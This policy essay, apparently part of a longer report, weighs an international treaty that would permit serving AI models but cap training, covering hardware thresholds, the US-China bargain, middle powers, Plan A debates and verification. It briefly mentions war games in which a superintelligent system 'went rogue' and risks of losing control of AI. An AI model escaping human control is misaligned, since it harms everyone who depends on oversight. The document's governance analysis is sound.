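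IFP recommends adding memory bandwidth to the American export thresholds, because fast memory makes the H20 good at serving models. A treaty meant to keep existing models in use would instead leave memory bandwidth unrestricted and limit arithmetic. Governments would have to agree on whether to limit serving or preserve it before their engineers could agree on any number. If they decide that large-scale serving is itself the danger, they will not accept any definition of inference-grade hardware.

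The date a limit takes effect matters almost as much as its level. American plans to restrict high-bandwidth memory leaked nearly six months before the rule appeared, and Huawei used that time to stockpile a year's supply, according to IFP. Treaty negotiators would need far longer than six months and would do much of their work in public. To keep states from stockpiling unrestricted chips in the meantime, negotiators could first agree on an inventory, then count every chip delivered after the inventory date against the eventual limit, including chips that a country's companies rent abroad.

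## Whether states would accept serving without training

A treaty that permits only inference-grade hardware needs governments willing to accept it, however well engineers define that hardware. Their willingness depends heavily on who else gives up frontier training. Every party could stop, or a few states could continue training and supply the others with the means to run finished models. Critics of both arrangements say that some countries would end up permanently behind, though which countries and how far behind would differ between the two.

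### Equal rules and unequal rules

Scher and colleagues propose a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP on training new models, which would apply to American and Chinese companies as well as all others. But the parties would start from unequal positions. A country whose companies trained models with 10²⁶ FLOP before the treaty could keep running them, while a country without such models could train new ones with at most a hundredth of that compute. The gap would stop growing, though, and countries could narrow it by downloading open models.

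The unequal bargain is closer to what the United States has already tried. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, a non-proliferation regime for advanced chips that would build on existing export controls. The abandoned US diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers, was a step toward such a regime. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the rule covered the storage of advanced models' weights as well as the sale of chips.

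Under such a bargain, a country would fall further behind the leader in training computation every year. If frontier training runs keep growing fourfold annually, the low end of Epoch AI's 2024 estimate, then after five years the leader would use about a thousand times as much computation as a country that started level with it but stayed at a fixed ceiling.

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare a non-proliferation regime, a verification regime, and an international monopoly, and conclude that it is too soon to tell which is most feasible. The unequal bargain roughly matches the non-proliferation regime, and the equal bargain roughly matches the verification regime.

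The usual precedent for unequal rules is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. As Scher (2025) summarises it in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, the nuclear states keep their weapons, and the rest of the world goes without but may use nuclear power as compensation. In an AI treaty, the compensation would be serving capacity. Unlike nuclear power, which doesn't compete with nuclear weapons, a country's older models would compete in every market with the newer ones that the privileged states were still training.

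### What the leading state gives up

Scher and colleagues say that their agreement cedes the American lead in AI. The United States would mostly lose the lead it expects to have later. On the first day of the treaty, American companies would still own the best models. They would also have the most hardware to run them on, unless the treaty capped the total number of chips as well.

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US-China deal, would require a larger concession from the leader. AI companies would have to publish their training methods so that others could catch up. In 80,000 Hours' July 2026 interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the project's Daniel Kokotajlo calls this "a serious concession to China". In exchange, the United States would keep its advantage in computing capacity. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* replies that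 China would nearly catch up on computing capacity as well, and would be much better placed to win a race if the deal collapsed. A serving-only treaty would not require companies to share their training methods, which should make it easier to defend in Washington.

The same feature makes China less likely to accept such a treaty. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the concessions that would attract China are the ones most likely to make the United States refuse, while China would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. Inspectors can check whether a country is complying with a treaty, but that doesn't give it a reason to accept terms it finds unfavorable.

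Even a willing president could not order the change alone. Friedman points out that private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, courts would hear property claims, and formal treaties need the Senate's consent. These constraints apply to a serving-only treaty at least as much as to Plan A. Owners of large training clusters would lose much of what they had paid for, and would presumably sue.

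Kokotajlo gives three reasons why the United States might agree anyway. Nobody can reliably control advanced AI, so a race endangers the winner too. A race could also concentrate domestic power in the hands of a president or the head of a company. And other states could start a war because they fear what the winner might do to them. He thinks one of these reasons might persuade people who reject the other two. Still, he guesses the United States is the less likely of the two powers to want a deal, because a country in the lead tends to think things are going well.

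### The rival that expects to catch up

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and contributed some of Plan A's text, argues in *Introducing Plan A* that signing would benefit China because it is losing the AI race and the treaty would enforce a tie. This argument depends on Chinese leaders expecting to lose, since they would see a tie as a loss if they expected to win eventually.

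A critique titled *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China sees itself as losing. It estimates that American models are perhaps eight months ahead and lists industries in which China leads, including batteries, electricity, industrial robots and older types of chip. It argues that a rising power would need a lot of persuading to accept one of the most invasive agreements in history. One of Plan A's authors conceded in reply that the argument that China would want a deal is much weaker if China catches up or fails to see that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, since whoever is falling behind gains most from stopping.

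Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he thinks Chinese leaders currently probably don't take loss of control very seriously and believe time is on their side. While they think this way, he says, they probably won't want a deal. He expects them to change their minds once they see that superintelligence is near and that the American advantage in chips will keep them behind.

Friedman objects that this argument treats disagreement as ignorance. Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still prefer a weaker AI industry that they control to a stronger one that foreigners inspect. They recently restricted imports of powerful American chips as well as weak ones, which fits this reading.

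The doubt about China's interest is stronger for a serving-only treaty than for Plan A. Plan A offers China the leader's methods and lets it keep training. A serving-only treaty would keep China some months behind permanently, though it would no longer have to fear the gap growing. China's government might accept that if it badly feared falling further behind, but it would be a poor offer if the government expected to catch up in two years.

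Export controls have added a practical obstacle. Kokotajlo points out that even the Chinese government may not know where smuggled chips are. If the United States and China agreed on terms but China couldn't account for many chips, the United States would suspect a secret project, and the deal could fail even though both governments wanted it.

### Countries that would run other people's models

Most countries have no frontier developer to restrain. They object that a serving-only world would make them depend on others for models, chips and repairs, and many of their governments are already trying to escape such dependence. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, called at Davos in 2026 for an alliance of middle powers to balance the largest ones. The British minister Liz Kendall has argued that democracies in Europe, Asia and elsewhere should share a digital system that relies less on a few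 powerful companies.

In *Programmable Sovereignty*, García-Herrero and Dutta (2026) write that, on the usual view of sovereignty, every state except the United States and China depends structurally on one or both of them. They call this the "N-2 problem." Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), from American and European research institutes, trace governments' new interest in AI sovereignty to their growing dependence on a few firms and jurisdictions.

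Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) finds that middle powers are short of nearly every important input, from talent and data to chips, and that even the US and China can't be fully self-sufficient. Most countries would therefore not be giving up complete independence if they agreed to serve AI models without training them.

Some states would be giving up a real chance to build frontier models, however. The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that a group of "bridge powers" could pool their computing capacity and produce frontier models within a few years, though keeping up afterwards would probably take much more investment. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. A treaty that stopped all frontier training would rule out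 this plan, as would an unequal treaty that let the United States and China keep training.

What "serving capacity" meant in practice would determine how dependent these countries became. It might mean an account with a foreign company. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Brookings, an American think tank, reports that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A hospital or ministry abroad that relied on either model would have lost access to it despite breaking no rule.

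Serving capacity could also mean chips on a country's own soil and a copy of the weights to run on them. No foreign government could then switch the service off, unless the chips needed a regularly renewed licence, as some drafts propose. Chatham House judges reliance on foreign open models significantly better than reliance on proprietary ones, though it is still a form of dependence. If new training were banned for every country, a country with its own chips and weights would not miss any large new models, because nobody would be making them, but it would still need replacement chips every few years. If some countries could still train, it would need new models as well, and the supplier could attach conditions to each one.

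Countries under equal limits on training would also have unequal power over the rules. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China would at first be the council's only members. Under MIRI's *Summary* (2026), either could veto the decisions of the agreement's technical body. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council makes the agreement easier to adapt because few parties have to consent. They expect other powerful states to join the council, but a country asked to sign before it has a seat has little reason to count on getting one.

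### What the others could be offered

Scher and colleagues first answer that all of these countries share the danger. If superintelligent AI would kill everyone, a state gains nothing by building it, and even a 10% chance of that outcome should be enough to make governments act. This argument is strong for anyone who accepts the premise, but governments may accept it too late. Kokotajlo's group has run about 100 war games, and in a fair number of them the United States and China agreed to shut down AI, but usually after a superintelligent system had already gone rogue. Network equipment that takes two years to install would not help governments that agreed so late.

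For states that need more persuading, Scher and colleagues suggest benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with sanctions as the alternative. But a country might fear the leading powers' existing models as well as their armies, and it is hard to see what security guarantee would reassure it.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) discusses such benefits most fully. O'Keefe, formerly of OpenAI, proposes that the United States and its democratic allies lead a group of states that would make three commitments: to regulate frontier AI at home to common safety standards, to share its benefits, and to keep chips and computing services from states that refused to join. The commitments support one another. For example, the benefits compensate members for the cost of regulation, and the controls on chips stop outsiders from undercutting it.

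*Chips for Peace* would let every member keep training models, including frontier models if it met the standards, so the rules are formally equal. But the states that control the supply of hardware could expel a member that broke the standards, cutting off its access to frontier chips and software. O'Keefe calculates that the United States and its allies account for more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

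O'Keefe lists benefits that recipients could choose from: subsidised access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, dedicated inference capacity, training for local experts, and cash. Recipients should take the lead in saying what they want, partly because some countries in the Global South feel that earlier programmes, such as those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, fell short of their aims. Chinese offers of technology with fewer conditions would compete with the package.

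Writing from the supplier's perspective, the American think tank CNAS (2025) recommends offering AI applications abroad to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing capacity. It also recommends working with the Gulf states under safeguards that keep them from overtaking the United States. A government that read both documents might reasonably ask whether the benefits were meant to compensate it for staying behind or to prevent it from catching up.

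O'Keefe warns mainly about recipients that defect. If a state could leave with its shared chips and model weights, the programme would have equipped a competitor. Capped hardware partly solves this problem. A country that received 50 pods of 128 H100s each, and managed to connect them with fast links, could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about five weeks at half their peak speed. If the manufacturer had built each pod so that it could not be connected to the others, the same run would take about five years on a single pod. The country could run models for its citizens equally well in either case. Shared weights remain a problem because limits on hardware cannot recover weights that a state has copied.

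In principle, a review clause would make the disadvantage temporary. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting their restrictions, including a record over several years of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), broad agreement that the methods work, and a single, internationally monitored project to continue development. They leave the details open to debate. A country outside the council would want a vote on whether the conditions had been met, since two powers comfortable with the restrictions could otherwise keep them indefinitely.

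States could also join in stages. Scher and colleagues would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts in its notes that governments might prefer smaller steps that keep the option of a shutdown open. Friedman, who thinks Plan A is unrealistic, also favours gradual steps: notifications, visits to declared civilian clusters, crisis hotlines, and some relief from export controls in return. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate at home first, then invite China to match it.

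Going first may disadvantage the United States less than it seems. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Kokotajlo believes much Chinese progress comes from copying American ideas. Both claims can be true, because a company that copies can close a gap quickly and then slow down once it has nothing left to copy. Staging takes time, however, and Scher and colleagues warn that chips will spread and become harder to find while governments wait.

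### The argument over Plan A

Critics of Plan A made many of these objections in the summer of 2026, but only the first stage of that plan is a serving-only treaty. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, countries would declare their computing capacity and pause all new training runs, probably by verifying that chips were doing only inference. After long negotiations, they would resume training under joint rules. The rest of the plan depends on much more training and a vast increase in computing capacity, with superintelligence arriving in 2040.

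The AI Futures Project calls the plan a recommendation. 80,000 Hours reports that the plan's authors put the chance of something like it happening at 5% to 20%. Friedman cites their estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years.

*Is it Actually a Deal?* first objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disagreements. In the plan's scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators approve it, American regulators are alarmed, and the US president and Xi Jinping bargain and threaten each other until Xi gives way. The paper argues that states sign agreements to avoid settling disputes by threats, and cites the World Trade Organization's dispute system as an example. Officials would be especially reluctant to sign Plan A because it lets each power destroy the other's new data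 centres, and they would want to know what steps come before either does so.

A co-author of the plan replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. The co-author added that openness about research would still be better than the present situation, even if governments had to muddle through each dispute. This is a fair defence of the plan's general direction, but it does not answer the critic's practical point that a government decides whether to sign based on what it would be exposed to.

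A serving-only treaty leaves governments less to decide, because an inspector can check a data rate or a number of chips without judging whether a new training method is dangerous. Governments would still have to rule on exceptions, on which research to restrict, and on lower limits as algorithms improved. Under mutual vetoes, as in Scher and colleagues' draft, the rules stay as they are when the parties disagree. This protects each party from new demands, but it would also let either block a tighter limit that the treaty needed to keep working.

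The complaint about surveillance is more specific to Plan A. By the critic's account, most computing would be inference in facilities where governments could tap the optical cables and read the traffic as plain text. The plan would guarantee deletion of users' data on at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, with weaker guarantees on up to 100 million and none on up to 100 billion. If operators filled all three allowances, about a millionth of the total would have the full guarantee. Plan A would also end the release of advanced open models, which companies can now run privately on their own servers.

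In a reply to the critique, one defender said the plan would still work without the ban on open models and with far more private inference. Alexander, in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, compares the rules on chips to those on controlled medicines, which burden factories and pharmacies but have not produced a police state. He also argues that much of what critics fear already happens. For example, about a dozen OpenAI staff debated whether to report a user's conversations to the police, and the company then banned the user's account. That person later killed eight people in Canada.

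Alexander accepts that losing open models is a real drawback. He also worries that a government might adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power and drop the parts that spread it. His comparison with medicines works well for registering and inspecting chips, but less well for taps, which would give governments access to what people write.

How far the charge applies to a serving-only treaty depends on the method of inspection. A device that counts bytes on a slow link does not need to read them. Scher and colleagues' draft also exempts groups of up to 16 H100s from inspection, enough for a company to run a large open model in private. The charge would apply to taps and to audits that examine customers' transcripts. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse central facilities and the tracking of researchers, but they think an unrestricted race would be worse because it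 might leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

Other complaints apply only to Plan A, which would put new American data centres in a country such as Mongolia and Chinese ones in a country such as Canada, within reach of the rival power. Friedman objects that the plan treats these countries as convenient places on a map, and that exposed data centres could tempt a rival to strike first. Kokotajlo expects some country to volunteer as a host in return for money and influence. A treaty that limits the links between pods does not require putting data centres within a rival's reach.

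### Limits that are easy to lift

A limit that technicians can remove by changing some switches reassures the government that accepts it and worries that government's rivals.

The problem grows with the stock of chips. Forethought compares the computing capacity that Plan A would accumulate to dry tinder. On its reading of the plan's figures, the stock grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year at the start would take

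365 ÷ 5² ≈ 15 days

in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A state that feared its rival might break the deal would be tempted to do so first.

Plan A's increase is extreme, but a serving-only treaty would also let permitted chips accumulate unless it capped their number, and demand for AI services gives every country a reason to buy more. A country with a million H100-equivalents in capped pods could in theory complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 56 hours at half the chips' peak speed, if it removed the limits and installed fast links. With ten times as many chips, it would need less than six hours. Real runs would take longer because there is a limit to how far a job can be divided among chips, but rivals would still have less time to respond as the country added hardware.

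Plan A would deter defection by threatening to destroy the defector's data centres, but Forethought doubts that anyone would carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation, which deters countries from nuclear attack, would here deter them from punishing a cheat, because they would lose their own data centres too. Kokotajlo accepts that the losses would be huge and says they should be, so that governments use the threat only against something worse. He argues that if rivals are not frightened enough to act, the danger is probably smaller. But governments can misjudge a danger, and he names bad decisions by regulators as his greatest concern about the plan.

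Forethought would rather ban new chips and chip factories and let software improve slowly. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a contributor to Plan A makes a similar suggestion and guesses that heavy restrictions on the chip supply might by themselves gain 15 to 30 years. Kokotajlo calls the idea reasonable but notes that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. It is less disputed that, under a serving-only treaty, a cap on the total number of chips would protect the other parties' time to respond, though it would also make AI services scarcer and more expensive.

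Limits built permanently into the chips would reassure rivals more than limits that can be switched off, but they would not bind every country equally. If the treaty collapsed, the United States and its allies could start making unrestricted chips in factories they already control. China would have to rely on its less advanced industry, and most other countries would have to wait for someone to sell to them. China might therefore prefer limits that can be switched off, or delay signing until its own factories had improved.

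### What governments have committed to

Recent official initiatives deal mainly with how companies and governments supervise AI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for internal controls due in January. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September described in *What's In A Name?* (the law firm Arnold & Porter, November 2026). *We need to draw a line in the sand* (British prime minister's office, November 2026) proposes a Manchester Compact on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The measures described in these sources do not limit cluster size, chip speed or the links between pods.

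Export rules offer a closer precedent. Alexander notes that American regulations of January 2026 require chipmakers to know their customers and to have an outside laboratory confirm that chips perform no better than reported. A treaty on capped chips would need a similar test, run by a laboratory that both the United States and China trusted.
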